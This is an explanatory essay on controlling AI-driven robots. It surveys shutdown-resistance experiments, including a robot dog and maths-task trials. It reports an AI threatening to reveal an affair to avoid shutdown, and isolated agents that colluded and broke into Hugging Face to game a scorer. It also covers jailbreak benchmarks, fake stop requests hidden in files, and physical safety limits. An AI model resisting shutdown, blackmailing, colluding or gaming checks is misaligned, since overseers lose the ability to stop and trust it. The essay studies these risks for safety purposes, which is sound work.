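After 12 milliseconds the lean has grown by about 5%, which a small push at the ankle can correct. After 2.5 seconds it would have grown about 9,000-fold, so a robot that started a hundredth of a degree off vertical would fall before the next command arrived. Huxiu's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026), an article on robot experiments with GPT-6 Astra, mentions an attempt, which lasted five seconds, to have that model control a walking four-legged robot directly at 50 commands a second.

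A person is too slow to fill the gap, because people need roughly a fifth of a second to react to something they see, and the robot needs about 16 commands in that time. Whoever assigns the goal, a fast automatic system, in practice a control policy, has to keep the robot upright without waiting for human approval. People can approve the policy as a whole, by testing it beforehand and capping the force and speed of the joints, but they cannot approve each command before it is sent.

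How much this weakens people's control depends on what the policy is for. The walking policy in the navigation tests turned three numbers into steps and had no information about the table with the blue X. The part of the robot that nobody could supervise in real time therefore also had the narrowest task, which is encouraging for restriction to tool use. A VLA has a wider task, because it produces the entire motion of reaching for a plate.

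The main concern is a policy trained by a language model, because the model writes the reward. A person still assigns the task of standing up, but the model chooses the measure of success that the policy is trained to maximize. If the reward counts only the height of the robot's head, the policy may learn to pull the robot up by the curtains. Berman and colleagues imposed limits, including four hours of training for the legged robots and a cap of 200,000 adjustable numbers in the policy's network. These limits restrict how capable the policy can become, but someone would still have to test whether it had learned the intended behavior.

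Delay also matters once a robot is walking steadily. At one metre per second, a robot whose model responds every 2.5 to 5 seconds walks 2.5 to 5 metres, about the distance to the table in Project Fetch, before a new command can change its course. An owner can slow the robot to a tenth of that speed, or install a simple program that stops it when anything comes close. The stopping program works because it acts without waiting for anyone's approval.

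A fixed arm is easier to control because it doesn't fall over while the model is computing. Berman and colleagues left the simulator running in the arm tests. They think a stationary arm controlled by a language model is already a plausible product for laboratories and light manufacturing.

### What a compass and a cursor changed

If a model's abilities depend on how people connect it to a robot, people can restrict it by restricting the connection. Without a walking policy, a model could not make the humanoid useful, so withholding the policy was an effective limit on the models of July 2026. Other limits would have been easy to undo by accident. Berman and colleagues added a "compass", which was just the robot's heading in degrees typed next to each picture, and it improved the navigation score of every model they tried it on. For the arm, they added a cursor that the model could move over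 the gripper's camera image to identify the object at that point and its distance. With the cursor, Mythos Preview succeeded in 16 of 50 attempts (32%) on a set of ten tasks, up from 3 of 50 (6%).

More elaborate aids often did little. Pictures coloured by distance contained far more information than a compass reading, but they had roughly no effect on performance with the arm and slightly hurt the stronger models in navigation. A view from behind the robot helped Mythos Preview a good deal but did not help older models. These effects would have been hard to predict, so if an inspector finds a robot too clumsy to be dangerous, that finding applies only to the model and aids tested. Other aids can be easy to add, since every phone contains a compass. Berman and colleagues say that a chat model can sometimes write and download its own tools to walk a robot dog through a maze. If so, a person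 may not have to supply the aids.

Work outside Anthropic supports the same conclusion. The Decoder's *AI models fail at robot control without human-designed building blocks* covers CaP-X, a set of tests from Nvidia and three universities in which models control robots by writing programs. None of twelve leading models matched the reliability of human-written programs in a single attempt, and even the best failed without human-designed building blocks. Using more computation on each task narrowed the gap.

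A change to the controls can matter as much as a new model. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* describes an experiment by Robocurve, a company that tests robots, in which GPT-6 Astra had to stand three bottles upright with physical robot arms. With the original controls, it succeeded in five of ten attempts and took a median of 16.6 minutes. Robocurve then added tools for adjusting the arms' speed and sending several commands at once, and the same model succeeded in all ten attempts, with a median of four minutes. The average computing cost of an attempt fell from about $164 to $13. The tools removed expensive waiting, but that waiting had also given anyone watching a chance to step in.

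Berman and colleagues call for ways to grant physical access with clear limits, so that a system can affect some objects and not others. Limits on reach and force seem more dependable than withholding aids such as a compass, because they don't depend on a guess about how capable the model is. For example, a robot arm bolted too far from a stove to touch it can't do so whatever aids the model has.

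### Any connected robot as a tool

The robots in these tests already let outside software read their sensors and send them commands. The future that Isola describes, in which general models can use any connected robot as a tool, requires little else. Most robots today run onboard software that engineers have adapted to that type of machine, so giving a robot AI takes a deliberate decision and a lot of work. A general model needs no such adaptation, so Isola expects intelligence to spread much faster through robots that people already own.

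FAI's *How Frontier AI Models Could Leapfrog Robotics Progress* (2026) adds a reason why forecasters might miss this. Robot models usually contain a small vision-language model that is already good enough at recognising objects and parsing commands, so a better general model has rarely led to a better robot. Above some level of ability, general models might control robots themselves or greatly improve how developers train robot models. Forecasts extrapolated from robotics data alone would then underestimate the pace of progress.

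On Isola's account, the decision to connect a powerful model moves from engineers to users, who would presumably have to give permission. A household might tap "allow" once and forget. A permission that expired when the task ended, like the bounded assignments Drexler proposed, would at least make the household decide again, but it wouldn't stop a user who means harm. Tom's Hardware's *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time* reports that leading models running robot arms attempted most of the dangerous tasks Robocurve assigned them. Because people assigned the tasks, this is misuse rather than evidence of autonomous goals.

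Roboticists disagree about whether general models will overcome the slowness and unreliability that Isola concedes. Williams (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* that Chong Zhang of ETH Zurich thinks one large model could handle both the reasoning and the movements. Zeyu Shen of Princeton doubts that GPT-6 Astra will take over robotics, because it reacts too slowly to sudden changes and is too large to run on a robot. Robots would probably still need a small model on board in case the connection failed. If Shen is right, cutting the connection removes the large model but leaves the robot working, so its makers have to decide what it does then, since stopping in place would be unsafe in some situations, such as on stairs.

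### Results for newer models

GPT-6 Astra came out two months after Anthropic's July tests, and scores for direct control of an arm are now far above 5.5%. In *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?* (2026), GPT-6 Astra specified the gripper's movements itself and succeeded in 737 of 800 simulated attempts, or 92.1%. The best entry on that test's leaderboard, a model trained on demonstrations of the tasks, scored 60.8%. The simulator paused during each call to GPT-6 Astra, so the model was not under time pressure. In *ManipScope* (2026), another set of tests, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 185 of 240 attempts and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 58. These tasks differ from Anthropic's, so the scores don't measure the improvement exactly, but the choice of tasks alone is unlikely to explain a change this large.

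Mistakes have worse consequences on physical robots than in simulation. Huxiu reports that GPT-6 Astra put a red block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only two of 20. In the real-world trials of *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026), the same model knocked over nearby objects and drove arms to the limits of their joints. Including examples of the task in the model's context improved its results considerably but did not make them reliable. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* found that allowing up to ten times the usual number of steps roughly tripled success on one set of simulated tasks, because the model could notice a mistake and try again. Extra attempts help less outside a simulator, where a mistake may break the object the robot is handling.

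The newest results come from Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), published on 25 November. Nine models operated a simulated version of the humanoid that no model could get off the floor in July, while a separate controller kept it balanced. Each model had five practice rounds per task, kept only the notes and code it had written, and then faced ten new scenes. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest with 71 out of 100, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 57.5. The original GPT-6 Astra scored 46.1.

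All nine general-purpose models walked the humanoid robot to its goal in every attempt without disturbing a package. They were much worse at handling objects. In 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, they put five dishes in the rack, and they never got an item of laundry into the washing machine. Laurente-Ticong reports that in an additional test, where the instructions said the dish was fragile, seven of the nine models broke it at least once.

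Anthropic expects people to supervise robots less closely as models get better at operating them. Anthropic and Andon Labs' *Project Pilot* tested whether models could make a small drone find and follow a person indoors. At its best, Claude Fable 5 matched programs that people had written with AI help on four of the five parts of the job, but it could not build an accurate map. In the full trial, it flew the drone into a wall it had mistaken for a doorway. Anthropic and Andon Labs warn that once models pass such tests reliably, there will be real pressure to treat human oversight as a burden. They point to programming, where people at first approved nearly every action an AI agent took but a few months later let it work for long stretches.

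In the repeat of Project Fetch, a researcher approved Claude's commands and Claude still finished about 19 times as fast as the better team, which suggests that human approval can add little delay. But the researcher was approving commands on a laptop, and one such command can start a program that then runs the robot. At 83 commands a second, a program approved once can send the legs about 5,000 commands in a minute.

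## The robot dog that resisted being switched off

A person who approves a program that will run a robot for minutes at a time has to be able to stop it partway. In February 2026 Palisade Research, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, reported on whether a language model would allow a robot to be stopped. *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* describes a model that was assigned to patrol a room using a robot dog. The model received pictures from the dog's camera and sent it movement commands. The room contained a big red button labelled "DOG SHUTDOWN". Pressing it would make the robot shut down at its next action.

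In 3 of 10 trials with the physical robot and 52 of 100 simulated trials, the model saw a person press the button and took steps to prevent the shutdown. Explicitly telling the model to allow shutdown made this less common, but it still happened in simulation.

Ten physical trials are too few to estimate the rate of resistance precisely. Three cases in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 11% to 60% (the 95% confidence interval), while the simulated result narrows the range to between 42% and 62%. The lower figure in the physical trials doesn't suggest that models behave better with real robots, because if the true rate were 52%, ten trials would still give three or fewer cases about one time in seven. The physical trials mainly show that a model can resist shutdown on a real machine.

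The model pursued the goal of staying on, which nobody had assigned, even though a person was calling off the patrol. So it had an autonomous goal, at least briefly. Researchers disagree about where that goal came from.

### Maths problems and a shutdown warning

Most of the evidence comes from software. For *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) ran more than 100,000 trials with thirteen language models. Each model had to solve maths problems, requesting them one at a time. Partway through, a message warned that the next request would trigger a shutdown. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it got round the shutdown and went on answering.

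*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes how the results changed with the instructions. With no instruction about shutdown, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of trials. When the user's message told them to allow shutdown, GPT-5 never resisted and o3 resisted in 2% of trials, but Grok 4 still resisted in 72%. Grok 4's rate fell only to 67% when the message made clear that the instruction applied even in the middle of a task. It fell to 2% when the instruction took priority over "literally any other instruction".

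Developers usually put standing rules in the system prompt, which a model receives before anything from the user. Schlatter and colleagues were surprised that models obeyed the instruction less often when it was placed there. Some models interfered with shutdown up to 97% of the time, even when explicitly instructed not to. This is a problem for robot makers, who would presumably want to put "allow shutdown" in the system prompt of every robot they sell.

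### Whether the instructions were unclear

Researchers at Google DeepMind thought the models were simply confused about which instruction took priority. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, they rebuilt the maths test for Gemini 2.5 Pro and read the model's written reasoning. They used a stricter measure than Palisade, counting anything other than an immediate request for the next problem, even an attempt to save work, as a failure to comply.

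| What the model was told | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown in advance | 7% |
| A shutdown message may come, and it must comply | 84% |
| Shutdown comes before every other instruction, with an explanation of how to comply | 100% |
| The same, but it will also be wiped and replaced | 100% |

Each row covers 1,000 runs. When the researchers delayed the shutdown request until the model had finished the maths, it also complied every time. The last row is the hardest to reconcile with a drive for self-preservation, since a system that wanted to survive should have resisted most when it was about to be wiped. The clearer instructions also ended resistance in o3 and o4-mini, over 500 runs each.

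Gemini's reasoning showed that it often took the warning for part of a puzzle. One researcher compared it to an escape room player who hears that taking the key will end the game early and naturally wonders how to get the key without ending the game.

A participant in a BlueDot training course repeated both experiments on o4-mini. With Palisade's instructions, the model resisted in about 15% of 100 runs, compared with the 23% Palisade reported, and with instructions in DeepMind's style it never resisted. But even with no failures in 100 runs, the true failure rate could be about 3%, and with none in 1,000 it could still be about 0.3%. At 0.3%, if a million household robots each received one order to stop every day, 3,000 a day might not obey.

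Palisade had addressed this objection in an earlier post, *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, which reported that some models still resisted clear instructions. Palisade then tried stronger wording, including "YOU MUST allow yourself to be shut down", which, according to Futurism, reduced resistance but often did not end it. The DeepMind researchers tried Palisade's clarified wording in their own version of the test and found that it worked less well than their own wording. They took this as further evidence that the models were very sensitive to phrasing, but acknowledged that the models might have a mild preference for self-preservation and that resistance might return in a modified test.

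Claude 4 Opus and Grok 3 received the same instructions in Palisade's earlier tests and never resisted shutdown, even when nobody had told them to allow it. Ambiguity therefore can't be the whole explanation, because some models resolved it by giving priority to the task and others by giving priority to the person trying to stop them.

### What it is worth to stay on

A short calculation shows why a system without a survival goal might still resist shutdown. Suppose it values only finishing its task, which is worth V points. A shutdown will happen with probability p unless the system prevents it, and preventing it would use time and effort worth c points.

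- expected result if it does nothing = (1 − p) × V
- expected result if it prevents the shutdown = V − c
- prevention pays when c < pV

Take a patrol worth 100 points, with points for each stretch completed, and let prevention cost 5.

| Situation | p | Points still to gain | pV | Does prevention pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody is near the button | 1% | 100 | 1 | No |
| Someone presses it at the start | 90% | 100 | 90 | Yes |
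| Someone presses it near the end | 90% | 10 | 9 | Yes |
| Someone cancels the patrol | 90% | 0 | 0 | No |

The third row matches the kitchen robot at ten to nine, with a few dishes left. Deadlines matter much more when the order is open-ended. Suppose each evening's work is worth 100 points, and each evening there is a 1% chance that the owner will switch the robot off for good before work starts. If the robot considers only tonight, preventing this is worth one point. If it considers a whole year, prevention is worth nearly 27,000 points, because it would otherwise work only about 96 of the 365 evenings on average. Scoring each evening separately, as Drexler's bounded tasks would allow, removes almost all of that incentive.

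An instruction or a penalty increases what the system loses by interfering with the switch. If that extra loss is D points, interfering is worthwhile only when c + D < pV. For a task worth 100 points, a penalty of 100 removes the incentive to interfere, because pV can't be more than 100. Telling a system that shutdown takes priority over everything else is like making D larger than any possible V, which may be why that wording had so much effect on Grok 4. This is only an analogy, though, because nobody has measured V or D inside these models.

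A fixed penalty fails if the task becomes valuable enough, since losing 100 points matters little when the task is worth 10,000. The penalty also has less effect if the system expects that its interference might go undetected. With a 20% chance of discovery, the expected penalty falls from 100 points to 20, and the robot in the second row resists after all. The penalty also covers only the kinds of interference that somebody anticipated. A kitchen robot that loses points for touching its off switch can still stand where its owner can't reach the switch. An emergency stop that cuts power without going through the software rules out some ways of preventing shutdown, but the robot can still keep people from reaching it.

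Thorstad objects to a different part of this reasoning. He argues that V can change when someone asks the system to stop, because the request is evidence that continuing may do harm. His dog would rather eat what it has found on a walk, but drops it when told to. A robot that cared about what people want would likewise lower its estimate of V when someone pressed the button. This is a good reason not to treat resistance as inevitable, but it applies only if the system has learned to care what people want and takes the button press as a serious request rather than part of a game.

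### Newer models and stop requests they can check

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) ran 63,000 tests on seven newer models. They inserted a request to stop into records of unfinished programming work and gave each model a way to check whether the request came from its authorised operator. Taken together, the models failed to comply in 0.8% to 3.6% of cases, depending on which of three sources the records came from. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 stayed at or below 0.3% on all three sources, while Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest failure rate, at 11.7%.

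In all three sets of records, models were least likely to carry on when the message said that the task itself had been cancelled. This fits the calculation well, because cancelling the task reduces V to nothing. Some of the reasons the models gave also concerned the task. When Kimi K3 was told to stop because it had nearly used up its computing budget, it wrote that it had to "quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". In the records of real developers' conversations, about 61% of the failures came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine.

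Most models did worse without the means to check, and on one set of tasks Fable 5's rate rose from zero to 23%. But the models that obeyed most readily were also the easiest to fool. When Biyani and colleagues hid a fake stop request in a file, Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 cases and Fable 5 in only one. The same trade-off applies to robots. Anyone standing next to a machine that is about to hurt someone should be able to stop it, but a delivery robot that stops for any piece of paper with "stop" written on it will be easy to rob.

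These tests begin when the operator makes the request, so a system that persuaded its operator never to make it would pass them all, as Biyani and colleagues point out.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a test of hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, had worked out how to exchange messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had received tasks that were unintentionally impossible to solve. They looked for ways to make the automatic scorer pass them anyway, and METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Agents joined even though they recognised that the attack was outside their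 assignment.

This doesn't look like self-preservation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by one of the investigators, describes agents that ended their own runs to gain information for the others. An agent that valued staying on would not have done this.

OpenAI had assigned the agents hacking tasks, but they were after a passing score, and some risked their own scores to help the group. So this isn't quite the pursuit of an assigned goal by forbidden means either. The agents resemble the kitchen robot that learned to aim for a bare table and threw away the flowers. A commenter on *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* had similarly suggested that the models in the maths tests acted as if they were still in training and a hidden grader would mark them at the end.

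Greenblatt estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity in the incident, and an internal OpenAI model for most of the rest. Yet GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models that almost always stopped when Biyani and colleagues told them to. A model that stops when told to can still go well beyond its task when nobody is telling it to stop.

### Tool or agent

The evidence best supports the view that models resist shutdown without authorization as a means to another goal, usually finishing a task that people assigned. Unclear instructions make this much more frequent. There is less evidence that models have a drive for self-preservation, but the task-based account doesn't easily explain some of it. Thorstad recounts an Anthropic experiment in which Claude 4 learned from fictional emails that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut it down. Claude threatened to reveal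 the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. *The AI kill switch just got harder to find* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports on a study in which models disobeyed and deceived users who asked them to delete another model, even though deleting it was the assigned task.

In the comments on DeepMind's post, one participant argued that the difference between confusion and self-preservation mattered less than it seemed. If staying on helps with nearly every task, a capable system can rediscover that with each new one, even if it has no lasting wish to survive. Another replied that a model which takes its goals from its instructions is "a powerful and dangerous tool", whereas one that carries its own goal from task to task is a dangerous agent. If people can set the goal, they can also write "always allow shutdown" into it.

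The second commenter seems right that better instructions can help a confused model but probably not one with a settled aim of its own. The difference matters less to the person pressing the red button, because neither robot stops. In some simulated trials, the robot dog also disobeyed an explicit instruction and resisted being switched off.

### Training a system to be indifferent

One could try to cancel the incentive by giving a system W points for being switched off, so that it gains from preventing this only when c < p(V − W). But W has to stay close to V, and V changes as the work goes on. The system resists if W is too low and gains by getting itself switched off if W is too high. The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proved a general version of this, which Thorstad explains. Under six assumptions, mostly about the consistency of the agent's preferences, an agent will reliably prevent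 its button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects from staying on, and will press the button itself if it prefers being off.

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between outcomes of the same length. Such an agent would rather clear six plates than four in ten minutes, but has no preference between any ten-minute run and any two-minute one. Thornley argues that it would therefore ignore how likely each shutdown time is. Suppose a robot earns 20 points if it runs for two minutes and 100 if it runs for ten, but loses 5 points if it tries to prevent shutdown. Trying would leave it with 15 or 95 points, which is worse at either length. An agent that ignores the probability of a longer run therefore has no reason to resist shutdown.

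Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, tested a way to train this. Their agents collected coins on a small grid, where pressing a button made the game last longer, and earned less if they kept choosing games of the same length. The researchers scored how evenly an agent chose between the lengths:

- neutrality = −Σ P(length) × log₂ P(length)

With two possible lengths, an agent that chooses each length half the time scores 1, the maximum, and one that chooses the longer game 90% of the time scores about 0.47. The trained agents scored close to the maximum while collecting coins efficiently in games of either length.

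The team also trained two small language models and gave them unfamiliar choices in which they could give something up to influence when shutdown occurred. Cullen and colleagues report that the average probability of making this trade fell from 0.62 to 0.30 for a Qwen model and from 0.42 to 0.23 for a Llama model. Influencing shutdown had been the most likely choice on more than half the prompts, and now it almost never was. In a later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* with four models, the share of such answers was 5 to 20 percentage points lower than after ordinary training, and 17 to 27 points lower when there was little to gain. This is real progress, but a 30% chance of giving something up to influence one's own shutdown is still far too high for a robot that can act physically.

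Thorstad's main complaint is that neutral agents perform worse. On one grid, an agent can collect one coin in a short game or two in a long one. An ordinary agent extends the game and gets two, while a neutral agent chooses between the lengths at random and averages 1.5. If the long game offered a hundred coins, the neutral agent would still take the short one half the time. A household robot could do badly in the same way, because it would have no reason of its own to return to its charger or keep away from the stairs. Its makers would have to include those precautions in its job.

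## Robot models with built-in limits: Gemini Robotics

A robot's makers can include a precaution such as "keep away from the stairs" in the text given to its planner, or put it in a separate program that overrides the planner. Google DeepMind does some of both in Gemini Robotics, a family of models for robots. The family dates from March 2025, according to Innovation Post's *Ecco Gemini Robotics 2*. Version 1.5 came out that September, version 2 in July 2026 and version 2.5 on 10 November. Like Shi and colleagues' robot, Gemini Robotics pairs a planner, called Gemini Robotics-ER (for "embodied reasoning"), with a VLA.

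### One instruction, from the sentence to the gripper

*Gemini Robotics 1.5* (Gemini Robotics Team, 2025) gives the example of a user who says "Pack the suitcase for a trip to London". With the user's permission, the planner looks up the travel itinerary and a weather forecast to decide which clothes to take. It then sends the VLA a step such as "pack the rain jacket into the luggage". The VLA breaks this step into shorter actions that take a few seconds each, such as "pick up the rain jacket from the wardrobe". It can carry them out directly or first write out smaller motions, such as "close the gripper". The planner checks whether each step has succeeded and decides when to start the next.

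Writing out the motions improved results on long tasks such as sorting clothes by colour. It also lets a user read what the robot is about to do, which the team counts as a safety benefit. The benefit is probably greater for engineers who read the text afterwards, because a person in the room has only a few seconds to notice a mistake before the robot makes it.

Gemini Robotics 2 can control a humanoid's whole body. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes Apollo 2, a humanoid made by Apptronik, walking to a table, picking up a watering can and putting it in a bin on a low shelf. The model is still unreliable at many household jobs. In DeepMind's own tests, reported by Innovation Post, an Apollo humanoid picked objects off a shelf in 76.3% of attempts but off the floor in only 45.7%. It succeeded in 92% of attempts to unscrew a light bulb and 36%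 of attempts to screw one in.

### Where the goal is kept

In this design, the assigned goal is text in the planner's context window. *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), Google DeepMind's summary of the current planner's specifications, lists a window of up to 128,000 tokens (the small pieces into which a model divides text, images and sound). The trained network stays the same whether the robot is packing or washing up. If a developer clears the window, the packing goal is gone, unless the developer's program has kept a copy. This makes the design well suited to restricting a robot to tool use, because nothing remains of the old goal to interfere with the next order. The VLA needs only the current step, which may last a few seconds.

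The context window can fill up during a task. If each second of video took 250 tokens, 128,000 tokens would hold about eight and a half minutes, and Parada describes tasks that last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions. A developer can keep the instruction and drop the oldest video, but the planner may then have no evidence that it already packed the socks.

Other text can also change the goal. The owner should be able to change it by saying "take the coat instead", but the planner can also read text from web searches and any writing its camera picks up in the room. A model might treat a note on the wardrobe that reads "everything in here goes to charity" as an order, where a person would take it as information. The fake stop request that Biyani and colleagues hid in a file exploited the same weakness.

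A planner that misjudges its progress can drop the goal too early or pursue it for too long. In *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, Hansen and Xu (2026) report a test in which the planner had to assign video frames to one of five stages of completion. It was right 57.4% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. It was much better at finding the moment when something happens, such as when to stop pouring coffee. Its accuracy there was 91.3%, with an average error of 0.96 seconds. At 40 millilitres a second, stopping 0.96 seconds late would spill about 38 millilitres of coffee.

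*Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes another team's robot system, which keeps the goal in a shared record along with the commands sent and the outcomes observed. When monitoring detects something abnormal, the system pauses the remaining commands until a reasoning model has reviewed the evidence. An owner could check such a record to confirm that the goal's wording hasn't changed, but the planner still has to interpret that wording.

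### What the ASIMOV tests ask

DeepMind tests its robot models with a set of benchmarks called ASIMOV, after Isaac Asimov, who wrote stories about robots governed by a few abstract laws. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) introduced the first version. "Semantic" safety depends on what things are as well as where they are. For example, a robot may put a cup on a shelf but shouldn't put a cup of bleach on a dinner table. The paper also tests "constitutions", which are written rules for a robot's model to follow. The researchers had AI models derive these rules from examples of undesirable situations and then amend them automatically, which tended to make the rules more general.

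Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues present a second version of the benchmark in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*. Its questions include whether a box is too heavy to lift and whether to hand a child hot coffee. Some concern the limits of a particular robot body, and others use video of a developing danger. In an example from Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, a model analyses a video of a child near an electrical outlet, identifies electric shock as the risk and puts the last moment to intervene at 3.5 seconds.

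According to *ARC* (2026), no leading model that Jindal and colleagues tested, including GPT-5, kept its rate of violations below 30% when it had to consider a robot's limits, physics and images together. Those were 2025 models, and the tests have changed since. ASIMOV-Agentic, released with version 2, covers the planner's work as the VLA's supervisor. Google DeepMind's *Evals* lists the abilities it measures:

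- refusing tasks that break the robot's operating limits
- triggering a protective stop when hardware fails or a person comes too close
- keeping the VLA from attempting tasks it is unlikely to manage
- asking a person for help when the instruction or the scene is unclear

ASIMOV-Jailbreak, released with version 2.5, is a set of disguised dangerous requests. Accounts of the results differ. Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026) says that Gemini 4 Argon, the general model that now supervises the robot's decisions, resisted 99.5% of the requests, compared with 82% for Gemini Robotics ER 2. UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots*, relaying a report by Ars Technica, gives 98.8% and 73.5%. It also says there were 1,500 prompts, so Argon would have failed on about 8 by Infobae's figures and 18 by UA.News'. Both sets of figures come from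 Google, and Infobae notes that nobody outside the company has verified them.

### What a good score leaves open

The improvement is large by either account, but an attacker needs only one working prompt and can reuse it on every robot with the same model. The score also measures only what the planner agrees to do. A planner can correctly refuse to give coffee to a child, and the VLA can still spill it on the child while carrying it to someone else. In a bedroom, the wardrobe door may hide the child from every camera.

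DeepMind also tests its models in action. During the development of version 1.5, over 90% of test runs took place in a simulator, which ranked the models much as trials with real robots did. A reliable ranking is enough to choose between two versions, but it does not show how often the better one would hurt someone. For version 2.5, Infobae reports that safe completion of tasks rose by 33% near obstacles and 43% near people. Without the starting rates, it is unclear whether the 33% rise was, for example, from 60% to 80% or from 30% to 40%. Safety and success improved together in these tests, so a more careful robot does not necessarily get less done.

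*ARC* points out that ASIMOV-Agentic neither certifies a complete robot nor determines what that robot may do at a given site. The paper promotes its own scheme for both, but the criticism is fair and consistent with DeepMind's own terms, which forbid using the planner for safety-critical work, such as in healthcare or transport. The company also says that stopping for people who enter the robot's working area is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania, Carnegie Mellon and Oxford think efforts to align AI with human values are falling dangerously short in robotics, according to GRASP Lab's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026).

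A robot that refuses an order in these tests pursues no goal of its own, so it can still be a tool. But if the suitcase robot dropped the rain jacket and pulled the child away from the outlet, it would be pursuing a goal nobody assigned. Almost any owner would be grateful, and it would be perverse to forbid the rescue just to keep the robot a pure tool. The designers can instead tell owners about the goal and let them change it. They should also define it narrowly, since a robot with a general goal of protecting children might hold the kitchen door shut.

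### Caps, zones and lists

Other limits do not depend on the planner's judgment. Robotics & Automation News (2025) reports that Gemini Robotics 1.5 combines reasoning about safety with separate systems for avoiding collisions. According to *AI Agent Systems* (2026), the controllers beneath the planner usually work within a set of physical limits called a "safety envelope".

The simplest limits are caps on speed and force. A program between the VLA and the motors can reduce any command that exceeds a cap. Halving a robot's speed cuts its kinetic energy to a quarter, which makes a collision much less harmful. An arm capped at 50 newtons can hold up about five kilograms, enough for a full saucepan but not for most packed suitcases. However, 50 newtons behind a kitchen knife can cause a serious wound, and a cap based only on force at the wrist doesn't account for what the gripper is holding.

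Engineers can also restrict a robot's arm to permitted zones by checking its position against a map, for instance to keep it away from the stove. This works only if the map is accurate, so someone has to update it when the stove is moved.

Lists of allowed skills limit what the planner can request. In Gemini Robotics ER 2, developers declare the robot's controls as tools for the planner to call. A list with only "pick up" and "put in the suitcase" is restrictive. But a developer can also declare the whole VLA as one tool. Because the VLA accepts instructions in ordinary language, the planner can then ask it to try anything that can be put into words. The developer also cannot work out what the VLA can do from that robot's training data alone. The Gemini Robotics Team found that its humanoid could perform skills that appeared only in data from other robots.

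### Deriving a speed limit near people

A fixed speed cap has to be low enough for the most crowded moment, which wastes time when nobody is near. A better rule lets the robot move fast at a distance and slows it as it approaches someone. Suppose it must stay at least d₀ from a person and is now at distance d. The remaining margin is h = d − d₀, which must never fall below zero. It never will if the robot uses up the margin at a rate no greater than a fixed multiple, a, of what is left:

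- rate at which h shrinks ≤ a × h
- if the person stands still, h shrinks at the robot's approach speed
- therefore approach speed ≤ a(d − d₀)

Engineers call h a *control barrier function*. The table below gives the limits for a = 1 per second and d₀ = 0.5 metres. Its last column shows the kinetic energy of a 60-kilogram robot.

| Distance to the person | Fastest permitted approach | Energy at that speed |
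|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m | 1 m/s | 30 joules |
| 1 m | 0.5 m/s | 7.5 joules |
| 0.7 m | 0.2 m/s | 1.2 joules |
| 0.5 m | 0 | 0 |

A robot that starts 1.5 metres away and always moves as fast as the rule allows has a margin of 1 metre at first, 37 centimetres after one second and 5 centimetres after three, and the margin never reaches zero. A small program can enforce the rule by sending the motors the lower of the speed the VLA requested and the permitted speed. When many joints move at once, the program searches for the permitted command closest to the VLA's. The limit applies whatever the robot is trying to do, so it would hold even for a robot with an autonomous goal, provided the robot can't alter the program.

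The proof depends on how accurate the sensors are and how quickly the robot can brake. If the distance reading can be wrong by 10 centimetres, the program has to subtract that from every measurement, which halves the permitted speed at 0.7 metres. Any delay requires a further allowance. The robot must also be able to slow down at a rate of *a* times its speed. Raising *a* to 4 would permit a speed of 4 metres per second at a distance of 1.5 metres, but the robot would then have to brake at 16 metres per second squared, which would normally make its feet slip on the floor.

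If a person one metre away walks towards the robot at 1 metre per second, the margin is allowed to shrink at only half that rate, so the robot has to back away at 0.5 metres per second. If there is a wall behind it, it can't keep the distance, however it is programmed. Backing away also looks like avoiding the off switch, since an owner who wants to press a button on the robot's back would have to chase it. A robot that stops when someone approaches is easier to switch off, though it doesn't keep the full distance. Designers who want the robot to back away can give the owner a remote control to switch it off.

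### What the limits cost and what they miss

Under the rule, a robot takes 1.6 seconds to go from 1.5 metres to 0.7 metres from a person, compared with 0.8 seconds at a steady metre per second. That delay is small, but the rule also prevents some tasks, which is more serious. A robot that stays half a metre away can pass someone a cup at arm's length, but it can't help them put on a coat. For that it needs a different limit, probably on force.

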